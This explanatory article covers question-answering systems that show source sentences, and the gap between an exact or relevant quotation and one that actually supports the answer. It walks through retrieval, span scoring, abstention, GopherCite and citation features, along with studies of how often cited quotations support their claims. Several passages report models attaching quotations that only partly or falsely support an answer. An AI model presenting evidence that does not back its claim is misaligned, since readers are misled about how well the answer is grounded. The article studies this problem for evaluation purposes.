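# Question answering with source sentences, and answers that the cited passage does not support

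## Question answering that shows a source sentence

A question-answering system answers questions asked in ordinary language, whereas a conventional search engine returns a list of documents. Many also show where the answer came from by marking a sentence in a source text, which the reader can check. That sentence may be copied exactly from the source and be about the right subject but still provide no evidence for the answer.

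The system takes a question and either a single text or a collection that it has to search first. In the simplest design, the output has three parts. The answer span is a run of words copied from the text. The evidence sentence is the source sentence that the system shows as support for the answer, usually the one that contains the span. The highlight visually marks the span or the sentence in the source.

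Early reading-comprehension tests mostly asked a program to choose from a list of candidate answers. Lee, Salant and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* that SQuAD, a dataset of questions about supplied texts, instead allowed any string in the text to be the answer. Another dataset, HotpotQA, also labels the sentences that provide evidence for the answer, which it calls "supporting facts". *What's in your Head?* (2021) used these labels to study yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bands Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith formed in the same city. A system can't copy the answer to such a question from the text, so it can only point to the evidence sentences.

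A commercial example is the "semantic answer" in Microsoft's search service for developers. According to Microsoft's *Return a semantic answer in Azure AI Search*, the service returns passages copied word for word from an indexed document, each with a document identifier, a confidence score and a second copy of the passage with some words emphasised. If no candidate passage is good enough, it returns an empty list. For the question "how do clouds form", asked of a NASA book about the Earth, it returns two sentences. According to one, sunlight warms moist air, which rises until it cools and condenses. According to the other, clouds form where air is rising and not where it is sinking. The emphasised words are "where air is ascending" and "descending". The passage answers the question well, but the emphasised words do not, because the explanation of *how* clouds form is in the sentence without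 any emphasis, and "descending" describes where they do not form.

### Links, copied answers and written answers

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early language model trained to attach a verbatim quotation to each answer. LaMDA, another model of the time, showed only a web address, so readers had to open the page and find the relevant part. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which introduced GopherCite, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) argued that a specific quotation lets people judge the evidence faster.

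Google's featured snippets combine the two. A featured snippet is a box, usually at the top of the search results, that shows a short passage Google has chosen from a website because it seems to answer the question. When the reader clicks on it, the browser scrolls to the same words on the original page and highlights them in yellow, as Engadget's *Google's featured snippets now take you straight to the info you want* reported. The reader can then see the text around them.

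All these copying systems give *extractive* answers, which consist of source text. A *generated* answer is one that a language model writes in its own words, with citations attached. Google's research tool Gemini Notebook, which was called NotebookLM until July 2026 (*NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026), gives answers of this kind. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, hovering over a citation shows the full quoted text, and selecting the citation opens the source at the quotation.

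Anthropic's *Citations*, which documents a similar feature for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives an example with a two-sentence document, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The service splits the document into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite, before the model reads it. The model then writes its reply in blocks. The block "the grass is green" has a citation that gives the matching source sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. The answer and the source agree almost word for word in this example, but the format does not require them to.

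Extractive and generated answers differ mainly in what the reader has to check. An extractive answer contains only words from the source, so the reader just has to judge whether they answer the question. With a generated answer, the reader also has to compare the answer with the source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) arranges answers on a scale from source snippets through quotations, paraphrases and condensed restatements to free writing with material that no citation covers. The study also timed people as they checked individual sentences against the citations. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, and the most freely written took up to three times as long.

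The main reason to let a model write the answer despite this drawback is that people find the result more useful. In the same evaluation, usefulness ratings rose by as much as 200% from the extractive end of the scale to the freely written end. One test question was whether two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, had directors from the same country. The version built from quotations lists each film, its director and the director's nationality, but doesn't state the conclusion. The condensed version starts with "No" and names an Argentine and a British director. Neither "No" nor the comparison behind it appears in the sources, so a system that only copies text could not have given this answer.

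Worledge and colleagues observe that a reader who has an exact quotation only needs to check that it has not been taken out of context, but this check is harder than it sounds.

### One passage, two writers

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) presents a scheme for explaining how a passage answers a question. Its first example is a three-sentence passage about *Howl's Moving Castle*. The first sentence describes a 2004 Japanese animated film "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki", the second names the novel it is based on, which has the same title and is by Diana Wynne Jones, and the third names the producer. The question is who wrote the film. The answer span is "Hayao Miyazaki", and the evidence sentence is the first one, which supports the answer.

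Now suppose someone asks who wrote the *novel*, and the system returns the same span with the same highlight. The quotation is still exact, and it contains the title, the word "written" and a person's name, which is roughly what a hurried reader looks for. But the answer is wrong, and the highlighted sentence doesn't support it because the sentence is about the film.

The system might also fail less obviously, by correctly answering "Diana Wynne Jones" but highlighting the sentence about Miyazaki. Readers who already know the novel would accept the answer without checking the source, but others would see no evidence for it, even though the supporting sentence comes right after the highlighted one.

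Lamm and colleagues point out that the shorter question "who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?" has two possible answers, depending on whether the asker means the film or the book. They suggest that a system could return both, each with its own explanation. If a system returns only "Hayao Miyazaki", it has assumed the asker means the film, and the highlight doesn't show that the question could also be about the book. Whether the evidence is good then depends on which one the asker meant, and the passage doesn't contain that information.

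| Question | Answer | Highlighted sentence | Does it support the answer? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the film? | Miyazaki | The one about the film | Yes | Yes |
| Who wrote the novel? | Miyazaki | The one about the film | No | No |
| Who wrote the novel? | Jones | The one about the film | No | Yes |
| Who wrote the novel? | Jones | The one about the novel | Yes | Yes |
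| Who wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*? | Miyazaki | The one about the film | Only if the asker means the film | Only if the asker means the film |

In every row the quotation is exact and the passage is about *Howl's Moving Castle*.

### Four questions about a cited answer

The example shows why "is the citation good?" is too coarse a thing to ask. It runs together at least four questions:

1. Is the quotation exact?
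2. Is the passage relevant, meaning that it is about the topic of the question?
3. Does the passage support the answer? Roughly, could a careful reader who knows its context infer from it that the answer is right?
4. Is the answer true?

A program can check exactness by comparing two strings. Relevance and support require a reader's judgement, and truth depends on facts outside the text. Meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting the next.

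A copied passage can be exact but irrelevant to the query. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers queries about language-technology research only with spans copied from papers. The paper calls the system "hallucination-free", which is true in the sense that it cannot invent text. Recski and colleagues also tested several programs for the copying step on 100 pairs of a query and a retrieved text, and the text had been judged irrelevant in 53 of them. One language model copied nothing in only 35 cases, so it must have copied from at least 18 irrelevant texts. One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection, meaning the examples left after researchers deliberately reduce a dataset. The search returned a description of a hate speech dataset that included many statistics but nothing about downsampling. Four of the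 programs still copied text from it, including tables of dataset sizes. The annotators judged whether a text would help the searcher, which is stricter than judging whether it is on topic. By the looser standard, the hate speech text is relevant but doesn't answer the query.

A source passage can be relevant to a question without supporting an answer to it. For some time, Google's featured snippet for "How did the Romans tell time at night" suggested sundials. After correcting the result, Google explained in 2018 that the snippet answered the more common question of how the Romans told time, and that the system's confidence in any text about the night was too low to show it. The source page did say that the Romans used water clocks at night, but the snippet showed a different sentence.

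A cited passage can support an answer that is false. In the same post, Google admitted that a featured snippet had presented Barack Obama as planning a coup, and attributed the error to giving too little weight to how authoritative its sources were. The snippet matched the question and copied its source accurately, but the source was wrong.

Some of GopherCite's answers are harder to classify. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, the model answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do that. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. Human raters marked both answers as supported but untrue. Calling them supported seems generous. A careful reader who knows that a passage describes a novel would not infer anything from it about real firemen, so under the definition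 of support given above, the *Fahrenheit 451* answer already fails at question three.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Some of that gap reflects the raters' leniency, because they accepted evidence that was fictional, satirical or metaphorical. Menick and colleagues also identify a cause that more careful rating would not remove. If no document says that Red Bull does *not* make people grow wings, a system that must quote a source cannot support the true answer, but it can easily find the slogan.

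An answer can also be true when the cited sentence does not support it. For example, a system may correctly answer "Diana Wynne Jones" but highlight the wrong sentence. The lack of support does not refute the answer, but the reader has to look elsewhere for evidence before relying on it.

### Why the problem outlived copied answers

When language models replaced programs that could only copy spans, they introduced a second possible mismatch. The passage may not fit the question, as before, but it may also not support the answer the model wrote. The first mismatch might be expected to become less common, since a model that can write "No, one director was Argentine and the other British" should also be able to tell a film from a novel.

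In an early example from GopherCite, the model was asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3". It answered Saturday 17th March, 1977, and quoted lines from the poem in which the shops close, the streets fall silent and the pubs run dry. The quoted lines contain no date, and raters judged the answer plausible but unsupported. A system that answers by copying a span of text could not have produced this date from those lines.

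Engineers have largely solved the problem of quoting sources exactly. GopherCite's designers could restrict the model, while it was quoting, to strings that occur in the source. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* described its citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents supplied. This guarantee is useful, but it only ensures that the sentence is at the cited location. The reader still depends on the model to choose a sentence that supports the claim.

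Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often verbatim quotations support the claims they are attached to. They gave fourteen language models 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of four American clinical guidelines, and asked for a verbatim quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached one to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, according to a language model judge whose verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The best model in the test reached 78.3% for full support.

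Hardly any of Claude Opus 5's quotations were irrelevant. When a claim lacked full support, the quotation nearly always covered part of it and the model had added the rest. One answer recommended counselling a patient about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily, started from 12 weeks' gestation, to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation supports the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. The advice may well be correct. Zhang and colleagues stress that a claim can be right without full support from its quotation, and that a fully supported claim can be wrong if, say, the guideline is out of date. When they had a language model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, which means that in many cases the model had read the supporting text but quoted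 too little of it.

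## How the answer and its evidence sentence are chosen

A system that copies its answer from the passage often looks for the run of words most likely to be the answer, then highlights the sentence that contains it. Other systems choose the evidence sentence separately, or write the answer and the quotation together. Some of these methods do not consider whether the sentence supports the answer, and others consider it only to a limited extent.

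### Retrieving passages

With a large collection to search, the work usually has two stages. A *retriever* selects a few passages, and a *reader model* then looks for the answer in them. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, describe a widely used retriever called DPR. They split the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network converts each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and another converts the question in the same way. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors:

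$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

$E_Q(q)$ is the vector for the question and $E_P(p)$ is the vector for the passage. To get their dot product, the system multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the question "Who wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle*?" has the vector (2, 1). A passage about the film with the vector (3, 2) scores 2×3 + 1×2 = 8. A passage about the novel with the vector (2, 3) scores 2×2 + 1×3 = 7, so the film passage ranks first.

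The two networks work separately, so the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance and then answer almost a thousand searches per second. But because each passage's vector is fixed before anyone asks a question, it can only represent what the passage is about in general.

The networks learn from examples. Each question comes with one "positive" passage $p^+$ and several negative ones $p^-_j$, and training minimises

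$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

which pushes the positive passage's score above the others. A lot therefore depends on which passages count as positive. Three of the five question sets that Karpukhin and colleagues used supplied only questions and answers. For these, they took the top result of a keyword search that contained the answer. As especially difficult negatives, they used passages that shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer. By this rule, a passage that mentions Diana Wynne Jones in a list of Oxford graduates could be a positive example for the question about the novel.

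The test of the retriever also counts a search as successful if one of the top passages contains the answer, even if that passage doesn't support it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR succeeded 78.4% of the time with 20 passages, compared with 59.1% for keyword search. This is a real gain, since a passage that resembles the question and contains the answer will often support it, but the test doesn't measure how often.

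### Scoring the answer span

The reader model processes the question and a passage together, so it can take account of how they relate. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the language model of that name, gives the standard formulas. The model produces a vector $T_i$ for each word $i$ in the passage, and this vector also reflects the surrounding words and the question. Training adds two more vectors, $S$ for the start of an answer and $E$ for the end. The probability that the answer starts at word $i$ is

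$$P_{\text{start}}(i)=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S\cdot T_k}}$$

and the formula for the end is the same with $E$ in place of $S$. The score of the span from word $i$ to word $j$ is

$$\text{score}(i,j)=S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j,\qquad j\ge i$$

and the system returns the span with the highest score.

The earlier *Howl's Moving Castle* passage illustrates how this can go wrong when the question is who wrote the novel. Its first sentence names Miyazaki as the film's writer and director, and its second names Jones as the book's author. The scores below are invented, and all the other words in the passage score lower.

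| Word | Sentence | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayao | First (film) | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Miyazaki | First (film) | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Diana | Second (novel) | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Wynne | Second (novel) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Jones | Second (novel) | 1.3 | 5.6 |

"Hayao Miyazaki" scores 6.1 + 5.8 = 11.9 and "Diana Wynne Jones" scores 5.4 + 5.6 = 11.0. The system therefore answers "Hayao Miyazaki" and highlights the sentence about the film, which does not support that answer. The formula gives 11.7 to the whole span from "Hayao" to "Jones", because it adds only the scores of the first and last words. No step checks whether the first sentence is about a novel, so that information can affect the result only as far as training has encoded it in the word vectors.

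When there are several passages, the system also has to choose between them. DPR's reader model gives each passage a selection score, which *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) describes as a prediction of the passage's overall relevance to the question. It also scores each span of text on how much it looks like an answer. The original system takes the highest-scoring span from the passage with the highest selection score. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) instead multiplied each span's score by its passage's selection score and took the span with the highest product, which gave more correct answers.

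Training reinforces this because Karpukhin and colleagues' reader model learns to raise the total probability of all the places where the correct answer string occurs in the positive passage. If Jones's name appears in four sentences, all four count as correct, even if only one of them says that she wrote the book. The final score also depends only on the answer string. DPR's answers matched the reference answer for 41.5% of Natural Questions, and a matching answer earned the same credit even if it came from an uninformative sentence.

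Real systems do give answers that their evidence sentence does not support. When asked who plays Oscar in the TV series *The Office*, the system that González and colleagues trained correctly answered Oscar Nuñez, but its evidence sentence described Nuñez as a Cuban-American actor and comedian. They note that this happened less often than other problems, and they removed such cases from their study. In another case, the system was asked how many teams are in baseball's National League. It answered 30, but its evidence sentence gave 30 as the total for the National League and the American League together, and 15 as the number in each.

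### A score for "no answer"

The formulas above always pick an answer, even if the passage has nothing to do with the question. This did little harm on the first version of SQuAD, where every question had an answer in its paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that this guarantee let models do well by learning to pick the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text implied the answer.

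To address this, SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions, each paired with a paragraph that does not answer it. Paid workers wrote each question to be relevant to its paragraph and made sure that the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called. The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but "Bald Eagle Protection Act" looks like an answer.

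A system that can abstain needs a score for "no answer" to compare with its best span. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) had already done this by adding one learned number to the lists of start and end scores, as if "no answer" were an extra word. In *BERT*, a marker at the beginning of the input plays this role. If $C$ is the marker's vector, the no-answer score is

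$$s_{\text{null}}=S\cdot C+E\cdot C$$

and the system gives an answer only if the best span's score is greater than $s_{\text{null}}+\tau$. Developers choose the threshold $\tau$ by trying different values on a set of practice questions and keeping the one with the best results.

SQuAD 2.0 was hard for the systems of the time. Scores use F1, which measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, and gives full marks for abstaining when there is no answer. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 on the old version but only 66.3 on the new one. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, and people scored 89.5. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting ones the workers had identified. Later the same year, BERT reached 83.1 on the new version.

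Training on such questions brings systems closer to testing for support, but the no-answer score does not test whether the passage supports the chosen span. It applies to the question and the passage as a whole, so it is the same whichever span scores highest. In the *Howl's Moving Castle* example, suppose that the marker's start and end scores are 3.1 and 3.3, which gives a no-answer score of 6.4, and that the threshold is 1. The best span scores 11.9, which is more than 6.4 + 1, so the system answers. It is right to answer, because the second sentence names the novel's author, but it gives the wrong name from a different sentence. Abstaining would be correct only if the passage did not contain the sentence about Jones.

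The threshold also depends on the test developers tuned it for. Nearly half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, and the scoring penalizes a needless refusal as much as an invented answer. A medical or legal service might want a much higher threshold.

### Four sources for the evidence sentence

The simplest way to get an evidence sentence is to show the one that contains the answer span, as González and colleagues did. The method optimises only the choice of span, so showing the sentence needs no extra training. It works reasonably well when a single sentence holds everything a reader needs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) observe in *HotpotQA* that this is true of most questions in SQuAD.

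HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions, most of which need information from two Wikipedia articles. One question is about the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone singer who died shortly before the album *Apple* was released. The answer, Malfunkshun, appears in a sentence that describes *Return to Olympus* as the band's only album. That sentence alone doesn't show why Malfunkshun is the answer. The workers who wrote the questions also marked the sentences that determine the answer, and for this question they marked five across both articles.

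These "supporting facts" make it possible to train a sentence classifier. In the version that Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2019), in *Answering while Summarizing*, used for comparison with their own system, the probability that sentence $i$ is a supporting fact is

$$\Pr(i)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}x_i+b)$$

where $x_i$ is a vector for the sentence, $w$ and $b$ come from training, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system shows every sentence with a probability above 0.4. Training minimises $L_A+L_E$, the sum of the error in the answer and the error in the evidence.

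The classifier is trained on sentences that people chose because they support the *correct* answer, so it learns which sentences matter to the question. Neither part of the sum penalises a mismatch between the sentences it selects and the answer the system gives. When that answer is wrong, the classifier may well show sentences that support a different one.

The results suggest that getting the answer right and choosing the right evidence sentences are only weakly related. In the easier of Yang and colleagues' two tests, which supplied the two right paragraphs along with eight distracting ones, their system got the answer exactly right for 45.5% of questions, the set of sentences exactly right for 22.2%, and both right for 12.0%. If the two were independent, it would have got both right for 10.1%. Nishida and colleagues' system chooses sentences one at a time, taking into account those it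 has already chosen, and is much better at finding the marked ones. It scored 53.9% for answers, 57.8% for sentences and 34.6% for both, compared with the 31.2% expected if the two were independent. However, an exact match is a strict standard, and Yang and colleagues found that people agree less about supporting facts than about answers.

Nishida and colleagues also tried making their system take its answer only from the sentences it had selected. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, even though almost all the correct answers were in the marked sentences. Researchers test separately whether systems normally use the sentences they show, by changing or removing those sentences. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) points out that some HotpotQA answers come from article titles, which are never labelled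 as supporting facts.

A third approach fixes the answer first and then searches for a sentence to support it. Menick and colleagues tested simple versions of this to compare with GopherCite, using 115 questions from Natural Questions. They took the correct answer and the right Wikipedia article, and picked the sentence whose words best matched the question and answer combined, giving more weight to rarer words. Human raters judged the result plausible and supported in 51.3% of cases. The figure was 3.5% for a random sentence from the article, 19.1% for the article's first sentence, and 83.5% for the paragraph that human annotators had chosen.

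This search looks for similar wording and does not check for support. Even with a correct answer and the right article, it failed almost half the time. Given a wrong answer, it still returns its best match. Researchers have gone further by training programs, called evidence agents, to find the most convincing sentences for whatever answer they are given.

The fourth method has a language model produce the answer and the evidence in a single output, so the model may invent the evidence. *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by numbering the sentences in the source. The model writes its answer followed by sentence numbers, and a program replaces the numbers with the exact sentences from the source. The model can still pick the wrong sentence.

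This model is trained to match the answers and sentences that people marked, so its choice of evidence is only as good as those labels. To get more examples, Lakhotia and colleagues first trained it on Natural Questions, where they treated the sentence containing the answer as the correct evidence. A model trained this way can learn the weaknesses of the simplest method, which is to pick the sentence that contains the answer.

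### GopherCite

DeepMind built GopherCite from a language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns, and trained it to give answers that its quotations support. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the model long extracts from the resulting pages. The model then writes a claim, a document title and a quotation, with special punctuation to show where each part begins and ends. A restriction keeps the quotations to the source's exact words, but even without it the fine-tuned model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time.

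The answer comes before the quotation, so the model's calculation splits into two steps:

$$P(\text{answer},\text{evidence}\mid q,c)=P(\text{answer}\mid q,c)\times P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{answer},q,c)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is the retrieved text. The model has the sources when it writes the answer, but it selects the quotation afterwards, to fit that answer. Menick and colleagues do not claim that the quotation shows why the model gave the answer.

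Human ratings shaped the system from the start. Raters saw pairs of responses and judged each one on two criteria. A *plausible* answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. A *supported* answer comes with enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer is true, without any extra information. Raters judged one answer supported but not plausible when the model was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. It replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing those words.

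Menick and colleagues first trained the model on responses that met both criteria. They then used 33,242 rated pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer and whether a response is both plausible and supported. The system can generate many candidate answers and return the one with the highest predicted rating. They also used the reward model to train GopherCite further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards higher-scoring outputs.

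On the 115 questions from Natural Questions, raters judged 50.4% of the fine-tuned model's first answers plausible and supported. Choosing the best of 64 candidates raised this to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for human answers and evidence. On 121 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations from Reddit, the best version reached 66.9%. Since the gain on Natural Questions came from selection alone, the model could often produce a well-supported answer that it did not produce first.

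GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to abstain, replying "I don't know" if the best candidate's predicted rating was below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to just over 90% on Natural Questions and just over 80% on ELI5. But out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, the system would give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20, so it withholds about 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it withholds roughly 11 good answers and avoids 19 bad ones.

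GopherCite still learned to optimise something narrower than full support. The reward model received the quotation but not the document around it, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the human raters. Neither the model nor the raters could therefore detect when the next paragraph of the source withdrew or qualified the quoted claim. The main training target was also raters' overall preference, which depends on more than evidence. In a comparison with answers from Reddit, raters often based their preference on how an answer was structured.

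Menick and colleagues list several other limits. The system treated whatever pages the search returned as reliable. It could use only one quotation per answer, so it could not combine evidence or explain how a conclusion followed. A quotation could be selective, such as one from a study that others had failed to replicate, or could present one side of a dispute as settled. Some true statements also have no short quotation to support them. For example, to show that no American president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to check every president's occupation. Menick and colleagues therefore regarded quotation as one of several tools that a trustworthy system would need.

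### What current citation features guarantee

Developers can now get exact quotations without building any of this themselves. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude models using the citation feature output citations in a standard format, which the service converts into the quoted text and its location. For a PDF, the location is a page range. Developers can also divide a document into their own blocks instead of sentences, and the citation then gives block numbers. Much as with the numbered sentences in *FiD-Ex*, the quoted words come from the source document.

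The documentation describes the results as "the exact passages that support each claim", but the guarantee of valid pointers covers only where each quotation comes from. The earlier Anthropic documentation that gave this guarantee also reported that, in evaluations, the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant quotations than a model that was only told to quote. It gave no figures for this claim, which is about relevance rather than support.

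Some material can influence an answer but never appear in a citation. Developers can give the model a title and background notes with each document, but the model can cite only the document's main text. If a company's name appears only in the title of its annual report, the model can give the company's profit and cite the right sentence, but that sentence won't show whose profit it is. The model also can't cite images in a PDF.

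One example in the documentation has the model extract the colours of the grass and the sky from the two-sentence document, with a citation for each. According to the documentation, developers should check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the service guarantees neither. A program can easily make these two checks, but a person or a separate program, called a support verifier, must judge whether the cited sentence supports the answer. If the model reported that the sky is green and cited "The grass is green.", the answer would pass both checks, with an exact quotation and a valid location, even though the cited sentence doesn't support it.

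## What it means for a passage to support an answer

A judge has to settle what an answer claims and what the reader may assume before deciding whether a careful reader could infer the answer from a passage. An answer span is often just a few words, readers bring their own knowledge, and sources can be vague or wrong.

### From question and answer to statement

An answer span such as "107,601" makes a claim only together with its question, in this case how many seats the University of Michigan's stadium has. The judge therefore has to combine the two into a statement, "The University of Michigan's stadium has 107,601 seats", and compare that with the passage.

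Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, made test cases from the output of a question-answering system. For the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?", the system had found a sentence in which "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon" visits Prague. The annotators wrote the statement "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister" and judged whether the sentence *entails* it. They used Dagan and colleagues' definition, under which a text entails a statement if someone reading the text would typically conclude that the statement is very likely true.

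Formal semantics has a stricter notion, in which a text entails a statement only if the statement is true in every possible situation where the text is true. In one of the test cases, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the statement is that the cardinal died in 1993. The text does not meet the stricter standard, because he could have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994. Dagan and colleagues still counted this as entailment because the context implies a death in 1993. Few evidence sentences rule out every alternative, so the stricter standard would reject many good answers.

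The looser standard still depends on small details of wording. A text that describes Time Warner as the world's largest media and Internet company does not entail that Time Warner is the world's largest company, even though the text contains every word of that statement. Zanzotto and Moschitti, in *Experimenting a "general purpose" textual entailment learner in AVE*, give the example "all solid companies pay dividends", which entails that all solid *insurance* companies pay dividends but not that all solid companies pay *cash* dividends. Both statements add one word to the original, so a program that only counts shared words cannot tell them apart.

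### What the reader may assume

The source sentence for the Michigan answer, "Its official capacity is 107,601", supports it only if the reader knows what "Its" refers to, which the previous sentences make clear. The sentence that names Diana Wynne Jones as an author also needs context, because it refers to her book only as "the novel of the same name". Dagan and colleagues replaced such expressions with the full names before anyone judged the text. A system that highlights the sentence in its original place lets the reader find what such expressions refer to, but one that shows the sentence alone may not.

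Sentences often depend on the text around them in this way. Lamm and colleagues examined 100 cases where a phrase in a question and a phrase in the answering sentence refer to the same thing. The wording was identical in only 12. In 35, the sentence contained a pronoun, a phrase like "the series" that relies on earlier text, or no explicit phrase at all. For example, one sentence reports that Grace VanderWaal "was announced as the winner", and the reader has to infer from the previous sentence that she won the 11th season of *America's Got Talent*. The missing information is often in the page title, so a judge should have the title too.

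Whether a passage supports an answer also depends on when the question is asked. The sentence about Sharon's visit to Prague supports the answer for someone who asked while Sharon was in office, but not for someone who asks today. Dagan and colleagues told their annotators to ignore tense, because the text and the statement might come from different times. That was reasonable for a test of language understanding, but a system with real users can't ignore tense.

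Readers also use general knowledge. Dagan and colleagues let annotators assume that a company has a chief executive who is one of its employees, but not highly specific facts, such as that Yahoo bought Overture for 1.63 billion dollars. The distinction isn't sharp. Their annotators accepted that a text describing Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state entails that its national language is Arabic, which relies on some knowledge of Arab states.

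General knowledge can help a reader interpret a passage, but it shouldn't substitute for evidence in the passage. Someone who already knows that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* will believe it whatever the passage says. A judge who knows the answer therefore has to ask whether the passage would establish it for someone who doesn't.

With these assumptions, the test for support has four steps:

1. Combine the question and the answer into a statement.
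2. Read the passage together with its surrounding text, title and date.
3. Take what the source asserts as true, and add only common knowledge.
4. Ask whether a careful reader who did not already know the answer would conclude that the whole statement is very likely true.

### How evaluators have judged support

Organisers of question-answering competitions had to settle these matters early. The best-known competition began in 1999 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams try out their systems on shared tasks. In 2001 the US standards agency NIST, which runs TREC, asked for each response to include a short answer of up to 50 bytes (roughly 50 characters) and the identifier of a news article that supported it. An assessor then marked the response correct, unsupported or incorrect.

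At TREC, "unsupported" meant that the answer was right but the document did not show it. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, gives an example in which the question is who the first black heavyweight champion was. The answer, Jack Johnson, is right, but the document only describes Louis, a later boxer, as the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson who was allowed to get close to the title. A reader could guess from this that Johnson had held the title, but not that he was the first black boxer to hold it.

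NIST calculated two scores from these labels. The *strict* score counted unsupported answers as wrong, and the *lenient* score counted them as correct. The gap could be large for systems that found an answer on the web and then looked for a document in TREC's collection to support it. Lin reports that one such system could not find a supporting document for about a quarter of its right answers. If such a system answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, its lenient score would be 60% and its strict score 45%.

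Lin also shows why someone has to read each answer together with its document. After each competition, NIST released a list of the documents that assessors had accepted for each question, and researchers used it to calculate strict scores for new systems automatically. To test this method, a person answered 100 questions from the 2002 competition by hand, using the document collection. The automatic strict score for these answers was only 53%, mainly because the list had about four documents per question and left out many others that supported the answer.

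The Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), a European counterpart of TREC, made the assessor's job a task for computers. In its Answer Validation Exercise (2006–2008), a program received a question, an answer and a supporting text, and had to accept or reject the answer. UNED's *Answer Validation Exercise*, the Spanish organisers' description of the task, gives the example question "Who was Yasser Arafat?", with the answer "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman" and a news sentence that gives Arafat this title. In the first year, the organisers wrote a pattern for each question, such as "Atlantis is ___" for "What is Atlantis", and a program inserted the answers. The task was then to decide whether the text entailed the resulting statement.

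CLEF's programs had to reject an answer if it was wrong or if the text did not give enough evidence for it. This is enough for deciding whether to show an answer, but unlike TREC's judgments, it does not separate wrong answers from right ones with poor evidence, a distinction a developer would want. Zanzotto and Moschitti, who entered the exercise, note that systems often gave a right answer with an inadequate text, for instance because the answer required a lot of background knowledge or the system had picked it by chance.

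Answers written by language models required a more general standard, because they can be several sentences long and depend on earlier parts of a conversation. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed one called "Attributable to Identified Sources" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In their main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". To check this reply, a reader first has to restate it so that it makes sense without the conversation, as "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out".

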